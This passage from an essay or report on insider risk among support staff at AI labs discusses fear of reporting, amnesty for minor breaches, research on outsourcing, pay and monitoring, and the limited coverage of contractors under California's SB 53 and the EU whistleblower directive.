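Workers may also fear the consequences of reporting. After the mass dismissal at TaskUs, an honest worker could conclude that reporting a colleague might get the whole team fired. A migrant worker could also lose their visa. The lab's contract could bar the contractor from dismissing or moving anyone who has made a report until the lab has reviewed the decision.

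An amnesty for small mistakes would also help against blackmailers who use a minor breach as leverage. If a caterer knows they won't be punished for lending someone their badge as long as they admit it within two days, the threat of exposure loses most of its force. The amnesty shouldn't cover someone who sold information. This is professional judgement too.

### Pay, outsourcing and monitoring

Outsourcing tends to lower the pay of support staff. In *Does Outsourcing Reduce Wages in the Low-Wage Service Occupations?* (2010), the economists Arindrajit Dube and Ethan Kaplan estimated that outsourcing cut wages by 4% to 7% for American janitors and 8% to 24% for guards, though they didn't measure dishonesty.

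*Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990) compared factories that temporarily cut pay by 15% with one that didn't. Theft rose where pay fell, but it rose less where managers explained the cut thoroughly and with evident regret. This suggests that fair treatment matters as well as pay. But Greenberg studied people who stole from their employer on their own initiative after a pay cut, so the study is weak evidence about whether a cleaner whose pay has always been low would accept a spy's offer.

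There seems to be no good comparison of insider rates between directly employed and outsourced guards or cleaners. The Tesla employee's sense of obligation to his employer suggests that direct employment may help, since an outsourced guard may feel that loyalty to the guard company instead of the lab. Direct employment would also shorten the reporting line, but a lab can do that more cheaply by giving outsourced staff a phone number to call.

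Studies disagree on whether monitoring reduces misconduct. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015), in *Cleaning House*, found that theft fell and revenue rose after 392 restaurants installed software that flagged suspicious transactions. Thiel and colleagues (2023), in *Stripped of Agency*, found that people told they were under surveillance cheated more, apparently because they felt less responsible for their conduct. The effect was weaker among people who felt fairly treated.

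These findings can both be right, because software that detects a particular kind of theft makes that theft riskier, while general surveillance may mostly make workers feel distrusted. A lab that searches everyone's bag at the exit, including the chief scientist's, gets the security benefit and is less insulting to support staff. Searching only the cleaners gives a recruiter like Kriuchkov a grievance to exploit.

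### Do hotlines and whistleblower laws cover contractors?

California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, protects AI whistleblowers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel, but only if they are employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This excludes cleaners who work for contractors, and most guards even if the lab employs them directly.

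The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers when they report breaches of certain EU laws. However, a company must open its internal reporting channel to its own workers but can choose whether to let others use it.

Both laws mainly cover wrongdoing by an organisation. If a stranger offers a guard $500 for a door code, the lab is the victim, and the guard may have no special protection for reporting the offer. Whether the guard can report it safely then depends largely on the lab's contract with the guard company and on ordinary employment law. A lab can partly test how reporting works in practice by sending an unbooked repair crew to the back door one night and timing how long it takes for someone to call security.
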